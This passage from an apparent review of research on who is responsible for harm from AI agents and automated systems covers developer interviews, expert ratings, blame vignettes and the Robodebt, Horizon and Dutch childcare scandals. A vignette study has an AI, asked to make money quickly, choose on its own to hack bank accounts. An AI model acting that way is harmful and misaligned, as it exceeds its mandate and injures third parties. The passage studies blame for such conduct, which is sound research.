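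By the same reading, 13 developers ranked information leaks first. This fits poorly with the conclusion that privacy came second to the product, since a leak from a bank's agent can hurt the bank's customers. But the category also covers trade secrets, and developers could worry about leaks for the client's sake. One developer who ranked leaks first said clients are always concerned about sharing personal details with outside tools.

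The exercise also limited what developers could rank. Someone who had not chosen wellbeing as a principle could not rank job losses. The menu had no separate entry for an agent's wrong decision about a particular person, so the refund agent's 1,000 wrong refusals would probably have appeared as inaccuracy. Often this makes no difference, because fixing an inaccurate agent for the product's sake also helps the people it affects. But it matters when the error benefits the client. Each wrong refusal saves a shop money, so a developer who looked only for threats to the product's success might never notice the error.

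Even developers who wanted safeguards had reasons to leave them out. Twenty-two mentioned the engineering work, 12 said that safeguards could make the agent perform worse, and nine mentioned lack of time. Seventeen worried that the safeguards were inconsistent, often because they also relied on language models. One developer had added a disclaimer about possible errors and called it "a crappy solution".

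Fifteen developers described risks that they were only partly responsible for. An engineer working on a banking agent said, "I'm the tech guy", and considered it the organisation's responsibility if the agent behaved inconsistently after he had done his best. Another developer's agent depended on a tool with a security flaw, but the team that owned the tool did not regard the flaw as a priority, so the developer's team could only look for ways around it. The engineer had set a limit to his own responsibility, whereas the other developer wanted the flaw fixed but lacked the authority to fix it.

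Developers also disagreed about blaming the people who use their agents. One described an agent as just a tool and thought the office worker using it was to blame if it worked badly. Another did not want anyone to lose their job over an agent's mistake. The first developer described what Elish calls a moral crumple zone and apparently saw nothing wrong with it.

The 35 people interviewed all worked at one company, which had an AI ethics board and software for overseeing AI, and all had already dealt with risks. Developers elsewhere may pay less attention to harm.

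### Professionals who had never met the standards

For *No One to Blame* (2026), Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues looked for conditions under which nobody can be accountable for an AI system, however hard people try. They started with 15 published papers, then reanalysed 27 interviews with AI professionals they had done for a broader project on accountability. Their resulting framework has nine categories.

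Three categories concern institutions: too many people and organisations share the work, the law cannot punish software, and the rules are unclear or unknown. Three concern the technology: people cannot trace how a system reached its result, software cannot be morally responsible, and AI works and changes too quickly for people to oversee it. The others concern what people do in these circumstances: they pass the blame to someone else, describe AI as inevitable or too complex to govern, and put profit before accountability.

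"Regardless of effort" is too strong for most of these. Nguyen and colleagues accept that an organisation can manage shared work internally by assigning clear responsibilities and tracking what people do. No reorganisation, however, would let software feel remorse. When they applied the framework's 20 more detailed conditions to the open-source agent OpenClaw, they found that it met 17.

Two conditions appeared in the interviews but in none of the papers. One was the assertion, made without a legal or philosophical reason, that nobody can punish an AI system. The other was that people who build or run AI systems may be unaware of existing ethical guidelines and professional standards, or have no contact with them. Nguyen and colleagues call this second condition "criteria disengagement" and assigned 20 interview passages to it. These may come from fewer than 20 people, because one person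 could supply several passages. Only 13 of the 27 interviewees were interviewed for their technical perspective, so some passages may come from lawyers or researchers describing engineers.

Criteria disengagement is different from moral disengagement. An engineer who has never heard of a standard fails to follow it out of ignorance, not because she has suppressed her conscience or a manager has stopped her. Ignorance is thus a third explanation for inaction, and training might fix it fairly cheaply. Nguyen and colleagues point out that another standard would achieve little if nobody knew about the existing ones.

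Knowing a standard may also have little effect if nobody asks about it. A robotics developer told Tricia Griffin of Maastricht University that nobody asks during development how the developer has considered ethical issues, but that someone will come back and ask why if people complain. In Bovens's terms, this developer faces a forum only after the harm. Fear of those questions could still encourage care, but without explicit guidelines the developer has to guess what they will be.

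### Engineers who know about harm but do not act

*Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers* (Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins, 2026) gives the strongest support to the view that builders care but lack power. It draws on interviews with AI and software engineers from startups, large technology companies, financial firms and university research teams. Every participant fitted the paper's description of "ethical awareness without ethical agency". The engineers knew about dangers such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions. Many could also describe safeguards they wanted but felt unable to introduce, according to the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026).

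Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins identify five mechanisms that stop awareness from changing the product:

- Responsibility fragmentation: engineers are further from users or closer to them depending on which layer of the software they work on.
- Compliance displacement: organisations leave ethics to tools and checkboxes.
- Incentive misalignment: leaders reward speed more than rigour.
- Financial displacement: commercial pressure wears down engineers' ethical motivation over time.
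- Institutional skill mismatch: organisations ask engineers for ethical judgements that they have no training to make.

Vlasceanu, the lead researcher, said that the people she interviewed "care and they know", but that raising concerns hurts them professionally. The factors she lists seem to support this only in part. Incentive misalignment fits her description well, because engineers who slow a launch may harm their careers. But responsibility fragmentation is close to what other researchers call moral distance, and financial displacement means that some engineers come to care less, which fits the rival view.

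One participant thought that all the concerns were valid and that "none of them get raised". Engineers might keep quiet because they fear for their jobs, have stopped caring, or expect somebody else to speak. Their silence means that nobody finds out how managers would have responded, so an engineer can sincerely believe that she has no power without ever having raised a concern.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) studies technology workers assigned to bring ethics into product development. Their companies' official policies, daily practices and results did not match. Indifference probably does not explain these workers' difficulties, because caring about ethics was their job. It could still explain why their colleagues did not cooperate, and the colleagues' disengagement may have left these workers with little power.

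### Disengagement or lack of power?

We can distinguish disengagement from lack of power by asking what each speaker could have done. The translation engineer could have measured bias, and the technical lead could have gone to more customer meetings, so their accounts suggest disengagement, or at least a very narrow idea of the job. The developer who depended on another team's flawed tool could not repair it, which suggests lack of power. So does an engineer's account in Widder and Nafus. His company's leaders cancelled two large contracts for ethical reasons, and he agreed with the decision but learned of it from an announcement. He wished that people like him had at least had the chance to take part.

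A larger set of interviews contains more signs of disengagement. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on 57 interviews with AI professionals from 2021 and 2023. When interviewees tried to assign responsibility for problems such as bias, they most often blamed the data. That is a weak defence for anyone who chooses the data or decides whether to test it, and one developer told his peers that they could not "blindly close our eyes" to it. Interviewees who saw trade-offs, such as the one between fairness and accuracy, consistently expected other people or institutions to settle them. Even a senior AI policy specialist described his role as informing the people who would choose.

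But one interviewee used his influence to block a government project that would have had his company automate decisions about university scholarships, apparently against his own interests. This case, the garment-factory project and the face-detection software show that some builders can stop or change harmful work, but not that their colleagues could do the same. A senior person can turn down a client much more safely than a contractor who fills in the ethics forms can.

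Some builders may care about the people affected and have the power to act, but be unsure what to do. *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology* (Vaast, 2025) draws on 55 interviews with AI developers in 2020 and 43 in 2023 about decisions with reasonable arguments on both sides. At the marketplace, an engineer might hesitate to pay every customer whose courier record is missing, because some of those customers are cheating. More contact with honest customers would not settle how much fraud the shops should tolerate.

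*Excuses, excuses* (2025) approaches the dispute from moral philosophy. Developers are central to the AI business, but the market treats them as though they were not moral agents, which allows them not to think about their own responsibilities. The article argues that this is morally unjustifiable. It compares what developers have told interviewers with the excuses that Thompson and Nissenbaum associated with the problem of many hands. It finds that developers see themselves as responsible for more than their assigned role, but they lack a strong professional community that could examine their choices, and often a workplace that lets them act on their values.

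An excuse can be true but account for only part of what a person failed to do. The plugin author cannot change the marketplace's refund policy, but that doesn't excuse her for neglecting the empty field, which she can replace with an error message or write to the framework's author about. An overseer who has reported the wrong refusals three times and has no access to the instructions has a much better excuse.

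The interviews suggest that lack of power best explains why builders don't change the large decisions, such as what an agent is for, who may buy it and when it launches. Clients and executives made most of these decisions. A narrow view of the job better explains why builders neglect technical details they control, such as defaults, tests and the choice of components. This division fits the academic's remark to Orr and Davis that clients decide what to do but not how. However, this explanation is an interpretation of scattered remarks, and none of these researchers tested it.

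Interviews may also exaggerate how little power builders have. "I wasn't allowed to" is more comfortable to tell an interviewer than "I didn't care", and some people will believe it even when it's untrue, much as Darley and Latané's students misjudged their own motives. Orr and Davis found that confidentiality made participants reluctant to give details of their projects, and those details would show what they could have changed. Researchers could check an interview against the speaker's permissions, bug reports and messages about one known fault.

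The samples are small and not random. Researchers often recruited through personal contacts, public email addresses or a single employer, so the interviews can show that an attitude exists but not how common it is. The Manchester researchers plan a larger survey to test whether their results hold for more engineers.

Few of the people in these studies seem to have worked at the laboratories that train the most capable models. Staff there are at the top of the supply chain when other businesses rent their models, but near the bottom when their own company sells agents, so it is hard to guess which of Widder and Nafus's engineers they would resemble. Laboratory staff may also have more bargaining power than most. Orr and Davis recall a case that they regard as an anomaly. In 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on drone technology for the Pentagon, and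 the project stopped.

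## Surveys and vignette studies of who is held responsible

Researchers measure how common an attitude is by putting fixed questions to more people than they could interview. In some surveys, respondents judge how responsible each of several parties is, such as developers, deployers and users. In a vignette experiment, participants read a short story about something that went wrong and say who is to blame. The researchers randomly assign participants different versions of the story, so they can attribute differences in the answers to whatever they changed. Most people who take part in these studies have never built an AI system.

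### A panel of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's anonymous ratings and reasons in between. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts took part, and 214 finished all three rounds. They rated how responsible seven kinds of party were for each of 24 risks, from unfair discrimination to weapons, on a scale from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible"). Each expert rated only the risks they knew about.

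Developers of general-purpose models received a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies for most risks. People affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3. Saeri and colleagues describe deployers as having moderate to high responsibility for many risks. They describe users' responsibility as "at most" moderate in one passage but moderate to high in another.

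The experts also considered users and affected people the most vulnerable to harm, so most of the parties they expect to prevent it would not suffer it themselves. Saeri and colleagues point out that aviation has the same division between passengers and manufacturers. But aviation has mandatory standards, enforcement and liability, which give manufacturers strong reasons to protect people they will never meet.

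Some experts justified the high ratings for model developers by citing the developers' control over design and default settings. One dissenter compared AI to a knife and argued that manufacturers held responsible for knife crime would make only blunt knives. The engineer in Widder and Nafus's interviews who compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment made much the same argument.

A single rating covered how far a party ought to act, how capable it was of acting and how much it contributed to the harm. An expert who thought deployers had a duty to act but no power could give them the same rating of 3 as an expert who thought they had power but no duty, so the ratings are of little use for deciding whether builders lack concern or power. Experts could also rate several parties as "primarily" responsible for the same risk, and Saeri and colleagues warn that when responsibility is spread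 over many parties, none of them may end up holding it.

Only nine panellists, or 4% of those who gave their type of employer, worked at frontier AI companies, so the ratings mainly reflect the views of people outside them. The panellists rated whole organisations rather than the people who work in them.

### Who caused the bank hack?

Carro and Lagnado (2026) recruited 689 people in Britain and the United States for the five vignette experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. In the basic story, a user asks an AI system to "generate money quickly", and the system decides by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts. In another version, the user tells it to hack the bank. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the losses and how much blame it deserved.

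The table gives the average ratings, with causality first and blame second. A separate group of roughly 50 to 80 people read each version.

| Version of the story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI chooses to hack | 51 / 50 | 80 / 74 | Not mentioned |
| The AI chooses to hack, and its developer had skipped security tests | 38 / 36 | 73 / 68 | 82 / 82 |
| The user orders the hack | 82 / 87 | 62 / 47 | Not mentioned |
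| The user orders the hack, and the developer had ignored a test result | 86 / 88 | 54 / 49 | 78 / 78 |
| The AI chooses to hack, and the story describes it as a language model plus a tool | 25 / 28 | Model 69 / 70; tool 78 / 79 | Not mentioned |

Participants blamed Brown much less for a vague request than for an explicit order. They blamed the AI more than Brown when it chose the crime on its own (a difference of 0.48 standard deviations) and much less than Brown when he ordered it (0.96). But they blamed the AI less than they blamed a person for the same choice. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and Brown chose to hack the bank, Brown's blame averaged 94, compared with 74 for the AI in the original roles.

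The developer's distance from the crime did not protect it from blame. Participants blamed it more than the AI that carried out the hack, and far more than Brown, when he had made only a vague request. However, the developer in this story had negligently failed to run standard security tests that experts in the story said could have predicted the failure. No version included a careful developer, so the experiment can't show that people blame developers just for having made the system. The model developer in the refund case might get a much lower blame rating, because nothing it did looks reckless.

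Adding the negligent developer to the story lowered Brown's ratings for causality and blame by 13 points each, or about 0.4 standard deviations. The AI's ratings fell by five or six points, which could easily be due to chance. Carro and Lagnado conclude that a new human party changes how people judge other humans but not how they judge the AI. This conclusion is stronger than their data support, because they did not find a significant difference between the two falls. They also compared the new participants with a sample from an earlier experiment instead of randomly assigning people to a story with or without a developer. And Brown's ratings for causality and blame did not fall when he had ordered the crime.

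Participants rated each party on its own scale, so they did not have to take blame from one to give it to another. Average blame for the user and the AI totaled about 123 points. When the story included the developer, the three averages totaled about 187. Outside observers apparently don't divide a fixed amount of blame among the parties involved. This is closer to Kiener's abundance of responsibility than to the view of the bystanders who each felt that the duty to help was shared.

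The blame assigned to Brown fell even more, from 50 to 28, when the story described the AI as two components, although his request was the same and no other person had joined the chain. A technically detailed account of an accident may therefore make the people in it look less responsible than a simple account would, so documenting every component may not make blame easier to assign.

The developer was also blamed about as much for skipping the tests (82 on average) as for finding the danger and releasing the system anyway (78), and the difference was not significant. Brown behaved differently in those two stories, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the developer's choice. Still, Bandura described people at the top of organisations trying to avoid blame by not asking questions, and the result gives executives some reason to doubt that this works.

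Carro and Lagnado argue that their results count against the responsibility gap, since participants held people responsible even when the AI chose the crime. But Matthias asked whether it would be fair to blame anyone for what such a machine does, and people's willingness to blame someone doesn't answer that question.

### Mistakes shared with an AI colleague

The bank-hack story made it clear who had decided what, but after a real mistake, a company often can't tell whether the employee or the software went wrong. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of uncertainty in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, which reports four experiments with 1,801 people. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI system or a human colleague. An audit then found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants.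 Participants rated the employee's share of the responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100.

In every comparison, participants assigned the employee a larger share of the responsibility when the teammate was an AI than when it was a person, by between 0.24 and 0.71 standard deviations. In the last experiment, which had 601 participants, those who imagined themselves as the employee took 55.6% of the responsibility when they worked with an AI and 45.3% when they worked with a person. Those who judged an employee called Jo assigned Jo 64.1% when Jo worked with an AI and 55.1% when Jo worked with a person.

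Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the shift partly to autonomy, because people saw the AI as less free to choose than a human colleague. In the experiment that tested this, the employee's share rose by 12 points, and perceived autonomy statistically accounted for about 5 of them. But participants assigned responsibility before they rated autonomy, so some may have picked ratings that justified the blame they had already given.

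The slider also let participants divide responsibility only between the employee and the model, leaving out the company that built the model and the managers who paired it with the employee. Within that limit, the results show how an overseer could become a moral crumple zone, because observers choosing between a human and a model picked the human. The study did not test whether they would still do so if the builders were listed, but Brown's lower ratings in the story with a developer suggest that they might be more lenient.

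The self-ratings are harder to reconcile with Kirchkamp and Strobel's experiment in Jena. Their participants made a real choice about money and felt about equally responsible whether they shared the decision with a computer or a person. In the loan experiments, people imagined a mistake and rated their own responsibility for it, so they may have reported what a responsible employee ought to say.

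### Describing AI as if it were human

Human-like language, such as saying that an AI "decides" or "refuses", might shift responsibility from people to software by making the AI easier to blame. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* with 815 people in the United States with no background in computer science. Most read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. Half the versions used phrases such as "how they think", and the others described the same technology as a mechanism or a tool.

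Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by how responsible each was for a series of mishaps, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for both technologies, the evidence favoured little or no effect of wording on any of the three rankings. For language models alone, they could conclude this only about the developer or deployer. The results for the user and the AI were inconclusive.

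Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI, to check that a single reading session could change anyone's mind. The articles changed their views of AI's effect on society and of safety testing, but hardly changed their rankings of users and developers. The data were 4.8 times as likely if the articles had no effect on the ranking of users as if they had one, and 3.3 times as likely for developers. People's views about responsibility may be too stable for a single reading session to shift, however the articles are worded.

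The wording of an incident report could still affect who is held responsible. Hou and colleagues varied the background reading but gave everyone the same short descriptions of what went wrong. They also combined developers and deployers into one option, so participants could not distinguish the company that trained the restaurant's model from the restaurant that deployed it.

### What software engineers report

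Surveys of practitioners come closer to the people who build and deploy AI agents, although many cover software in general. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers what ethical concerns they had and what they felt able to do about them. Because the study did not start from a list of principles such as fairness, engineers could raise objections to the purpose of their work, including its military uses. The 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees came from five continents, and some worked for non-profits, contractors or firms outside the technology industry.

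Engineers who tried to resolve their concerns were hindered by their employers' incentives and their own insecure positions. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve them. Widder and colleagues concluded that engineers need to build collective power to resolve ethical problems, in addition to getting help identifying them. This supports the view that builders care but can't act, though engineers who answer a survey about ethical concerns probably have more such concerns than their colleagues do.

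Regret seems common too. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a paper from the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, based on a 2024 survey of 421 developers. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current employer.

That is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers generally don't care. But regret doesn't show whether a developer could have stopped the harm with an email or, like the lorry driver in Williams's example, could not have prevented it. Reporting no regret is just as ambiguous, because some of those developers may have worked only on harmless projects and others may never have heard about the harm. A survey needs to ask about concern and power separately, as *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) did when it asked 217 software practitioners which ethical problems they saw in their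 software and how far they felt able to mitigate them.

### Blame from outside and responsibility from inside

Outsiders and engineers seem to disagree about which end of the supply chain has more control. The Delphi experts gave some of their highest ratings to the companies that make general-purpose models. The engineers in Widder and Nafus's interviews thought the people closest to a product's final use had the most control.

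Part of this disagreement may be about who "the developer" is. The experts rated companies, while the engineers were talking about themselves. A company can be highly responsible for a default setting that none of its engineers could change alone. But that doesn't excuse all of the engineers. According to *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), 40 developers had some authority to intervene in the systems they worked on but often did not realise how many ethical decisions they were making.

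A blame rating is also a poor measure of what a builder feels. Readers of the story about Henry Brown learn that the bank lost money and that the developer skipped its tests. The plugin author in the refund case has no such summary. Readers might give her 60 out of 100 for blame while she feels nothing, because she has never heard of the 1,000 customers. Even people who know all the facts judge themselves more gently than they judge others. Participants who imagined being the employee, for example, took a smaller share than others gave to Jo.

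How responsible people feel is a poor guide to how they act. In both the Jena experiment and the dice experiments, feelings of responsibility and behaviour did not clearly change together. Neither Carro and Lagnado nor Nyilasy and colleagues measured what anyone did after assigning blame.

Public blame could still influence builders who expect it, but it might not make them more careful. A company that expects blame can run more tests, or it can try to make someone else responsible for supervision. In the bank-hack story, the negligent developer said users were supposed to watch the AI continuously, and Brown had gone out to buy groceries. Even so, participants blamed the developer more than twice as much as Brown.

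## Public inquiries into harmful automated systems

Unlike the readers of a vignette, people who investigate a real failure have to establish who knew what, and when. A public inquiry can usually demand internal emails and make people testify under oath. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which examined Australia's unlawful scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, received more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses. The documents were often better evidence than the testimony, and the Commission quoted emails and briefs at length because direct evidence of what had happened was "so lacking".

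The officials, lawyers and engineers behind the systems in this section were in a similar position to people who build AI agents, because they affected thousands of strangers through software. The systems themselves were not AI agents. Robodebt applied simple arithmetic to tax records, and Horizon kept the accounts of British post office branches. The Dutch tax authority applied strict rules to childcare benefits and used a statistical model to help choose which claims to check. Robodebt did resemble an agent in one respect, since it could issue a debt without any official looking at the case.

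### How Robodebt produced false debts

Robodebt ran from 2015 to 2019. The Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits, compared the income people declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. The law based benefits on what a person earned each fortnight, but an employer's figure often covered a whole year. If the person didn't explain the difference, the system divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights and treated the average as their real income for each fortnight. The Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes this method, known as income averaging.

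Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. She truthfully reports no income while on benefits, so she owes nothing. Her employer reports $13,000, which is an average of $500 for each of the year's 26 fortnights. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 (a simplified rule), the system calculates an overpayment of $200 a fortnight, or $2,600 in total. A 10% penalty, which officials called a "recovery fee", brings the bill to $2,860.

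The department had compared these records for years, but previously a compliance officer examined the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week.

Staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. The expected savings depended on keeping officials out of the process. Officials therefore created some of their distance from recipients on purpose, which makes their ignorance of the consequences harder to excuse. Only about 40% of people had made contact in early pilots, so managers could have predicted that averaging would decide most cases. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

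The government eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off another $1.751 billion in debts. Some of these people may have owed something, but averaging could not show how much.

### Five years of warnings

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which oversaw welfare policy, doubted that averaging fitted the law | The proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change |
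| December 2016 and January 2017 | The press reported wrong debts and a young man's suicide, and a national welfare council wrote to the minister | Ministers defended the scheme, and Social Services obtained new in-house advice that allowed averaging "as a last resort" |
| While the scheme was running | Tribunal members overturned debts that rested only on averaging | Human Services corrected those cases and otherwise ignored the decisions |
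| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice stated that averaging was not permissible | Nobody finalised the advice or acted on it |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors found no legal basis for averaging in a case before the Federal Court | Human Services tried to end the case by recalculating the debt as zero, and also sought the Solicitor-General's opinion |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not establish a debt | Two months later, the government stopped raising debts on that basis |

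Until late 2016, many people could have worked on Robodebt without knowing what it did to recipients. After that, the victims' stories were widely reported, so lack of contact with recipients no longer explains why the scheme ran for almost three more years. People do not necessarily stop a harmful system when they learn whom it hurts, at least if their superiors are counting on the savings.

Ministers also gave the public a reason to discount the complaints by presenting the scheme as a way to recover taxpayers' money from the undeserving. The Royal Commission found that welfare fraud was minuscule. Portraying recipients as undeserving is close to what Bandura called attribution of blame, and it would have worked equally well on someone who had met a recipient.

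### Officials who did not know and officials who concealed

The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which held 35 days of private hearings. The resulting report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), concludes that two of the six engaged in serious corrupt conduct and the other four did not.

Some of the failure was due to ignorance. The investigators found that the branch behind the scheme had a "profound ignorance" of social security law, did not properly involve its own department's lawyers, and worked to an unrealistic timetable. Dividing the work between two departments made this worse. LSJ reports that the Royal Commission found no evidence that Social Services had shared its November 2014 legal advice with Human Services at the time. But Human Services knew of the legal problem by February 2015, when it told ministers in a briefing that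 the scheme would need a change in the law.

Scott Morrison, the social services minister, approved further work on the basis of that briefing. The proposal that went to Cabinet a month later stated that no legislation was necessary. The Royal Commission suspected that he either knew this was misleading or dishonestly avoided asking. The anti-corruption investigators cleared him, accepting that ministers had to rely on departments to check such things. Robodebt was one of 51 proposals in his portfolio's budget submission. Normal working methods diffused responsibility, because each person had an honest reason not to look once someone else had signed the checklist.

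Lawyers and consultants also left the decisive question to somebody else. According to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023), a former deputy general counsel at Human Services testified that he had raised concerns in 2017, and Royal Commissioner Catherine Holmes called the departmental advice on averaging "about as lame as you can get". *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) describes Holmes's wider finding that the departments' legal teams lacked a consistent professional ethos. Leaving the 2018 advice as a draft was especially convenient because it let officials treat the question as unsettled.

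The consulting firm PwC agreed to review the scheme for $853,859, according to the Northern Daily Leader. It gave the department a PowerPoint presentation but never handed over its longer, more critical report. A PwC partner testified that the department had indicated the presentation would be enough. According to The New Daily (2023), Holmes replied that his evidence "challenges credulity" and suggested that someone had given the firm "a nod and a wink".

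The Royal Commission concluded that Kathryn Campbell, who ran Human Services, had decided not to finalise the report. The anti-corruption investigators later obtained eight documents from PwC, none of which recorded such a decision or an informal signal to that effect. They found that Campbell had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

Other conduct was clearly deliberate. In February 2015, Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, told officials at Social Services that the scheme would not use averaging, although he knew it would. His lawyers argued that he had acted on a superior's instructions, and he described being exhausted by her constant demands. The investigators concluded that he probably "gave up insisting on integrity in favour of a quieter life". They thought the circumstances might lessen his moral culpability, but noted that Australian law has no general defence of superior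 orders.

This misled Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, among others. Two years later, she misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about the government. On 23 February 2017, her department was preparing a reply to his request for any legal advice on averaging. The draft at 11:00 am mentioned both the unfavourable advice from 2014 and the favourable advice from 2017, but the reply sent at 4:21 pm mentioned only the favourable advice.

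None of the people who could have made the change remembered doing it. The case could have remained an example of Thompson's problem of many hands, but the investigators used emails and testimony to narrow the possibilities, and Wilson eventually conceded that she had probably made the change. A responsible person may therefore be hard to find because records are missing or memories are poor, rather than because no one was responsible.

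Her case also suggests how neglect can lead to concealment. The investigators criticised her for failing to check that Human Services had kept its promise not to use averaging. By 2017, a full answer to the Ombudsman would probably have exposed that failure.

Withnell and Wilson will not be prosecuted on these findings, because criminal courts cannot use the admissions that the investigators compelled them to make. People may still be to blame for the rest, even though the investigators cleared the other four. The investigators agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms of "serious maladministration", but maladministration is often not corruption in the legal sense. They also quoted a judge's advice to prefer a stuff-up to a conspiracy as an explanation. Robodebt seems to have been a blunder that some officials then concealed.

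In June 2026, a judge approved $475 million in compensation for about 125,000 Robodebt victims, an average of $3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. The budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save $1.7 billion. Taxpayers bore the cost, so the settlement did little to hold any particular official accountable for the debts.

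### Fujitsu's engineers and the Horizon prosecutions

Horizon, the accounting system Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, had faults that sometimes created shortfalls in branch accounts when no money was missing. The Post Office held sub-postmasters, the contractors who ran local branches, responsible for these shortfalls. About 1,000 people were prosecuted and all but 50 to 60 were convicted, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*. The public inquiry linked the scandal to 13 suicides.

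The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has not finished reporting. Its chair, Sir Wyn Williams, published Volume 1, on the human impact and compensation, in July 2025. When he gave a progress update a year later, the inquiry's website listed no further volume, so his conclusions about most individuals' conduct were still to come. But Volume 1 already states that a number of Fujitsu and Post Office employees knew that Horizon Online, the version introduced in 2010, could show gains and losses that the inquiry's *Introduction* calls "illusory".

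Fujitsu's engineers had known about faults in the earlier version too. A 2019 High Court judgment on Horizon quotes an internal message from 2006 in which Anne Chambers, a support specialist, wrote that one problem had been around for years and affected several branches most weeks. Engineers in her unit mostly encountered such problems as support tickets and event logs. Someone who fixed a problem might never learn that the Post Office was demanding money from the person who had reported it.

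That explanation does not work for engineers who testified in court. Chambers gave evidence in the Post Office's civil case against Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Yorkshire, who lost and went bankrupt. Afterwards, too late to help him, she wrote an internal note criticising Fujitsu's failure to disclose relevant evidence. She had known that certain event logs existed but had not been sure whether anyone had disclosed them. This is an unusually clear record of diffusion of responsibility, because she had the technical knowledge and other people handled disclosure. Her note also shows that she cared enough to complain.

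Gareth Jenkins, a senior Fujitsu engineer, gave evidence for the prosecution at the 2010 trial of Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster who went to prison while pregnant. In 2013, a barrister advised the Post Office that Jenkins had failed to disclose bugs he knew about and had breached his duty as an expert witness. Jenkins told the inquiry in 2024 that he had not understood what that duty required. If so, his silence was partly due to ignorance of his legal duties rather than of the software. The inquiry's chair, Wyn Williams, has yet to publish his findings on this.

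Both engineers had been in court for a case against a particular sub-postmaster. According to Bauman's theory, seeing the accused should make harm harder to ignore, but it evidently wasn't enough here. One reason may be that the court gave each witness a narrow technical task. Another is that an engineer who believes Horizon generally works can believe the sub-postmaster is a thief.

Dividing the work between the Post Office and Fujitsu made it easier to leave the problem to somebody else. As BTW Media observes, Fujitsu did not itself prosecute sub-postmasters, but it controlled technical evidence that the prosecutions relied on. The Post Office could cite Fujitsu's expertise, and Fujitsu could respond that the Post Office made the decisions. A model developer and the company that deploys its agent could shift blame to each other in the same way.

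The Post Office's later conduct looks more like concealment. According to the inquiry, its senior people "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (quoted in Payne, 2025). The 2013 advice on Jenkins did not reach the convicted sub-postmasters until their appeals in 2020. By 2013 a lawyer had identified the problem, the witness and the duty to act, so neither distance nor the number of people involved explains the seven-year delay.

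Victims had received more than £1.2 billion, according to *We apologise unreservedly*, the Post Office's response to Volume 1. In June 2026, MPs were still urging Fujitsu to make an interim payment "immediately", according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*. Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026* reports that police are investigating Fujitsu's role and that Castleton is suing both Fujitsu and the Post Office. Fujitsu, which built the system, has therefore been much slower to face financial consequences than the people who used it.

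### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance, but parents had to pay part of the cost themselves. If a parent couldn't prove she had paid her full share, the authority reclaimed the whole year's allowance. Many officials believed the law left them no choice. A mother who had received €12,000 and was €200 short on her share could have to repay all €12,000. The authority also wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, and its risk model used nationality to help select claims for checking.

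In *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a Dutch parliamentary committee blamed the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts. Each had left the matter to another. Parliament had passed a strict law, officials had applied it strictly, and judges had upheld their decisions. The government resigned in January 2021.

The courts' part in the scandal complicates the claim that officials lacked power. For years, the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, agreed that the authority had to reclaim everything. In October 2019, it decided that the same law allowed the authority to reclaim a proportionate amount instead. Officials who said they had no discretion may have been sincere, but that limit came from an interpretation that somebody could have challenged earlier. Similarly, an operator who believes that a refund policy forbids exceptions may never have asked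 whether it does.

In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote a memo arguing that it had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors knew of the problem and could have acted, but they did not follow her advice. Parliament did not learn of the memo until 2020.

### The bias of studying only disasters

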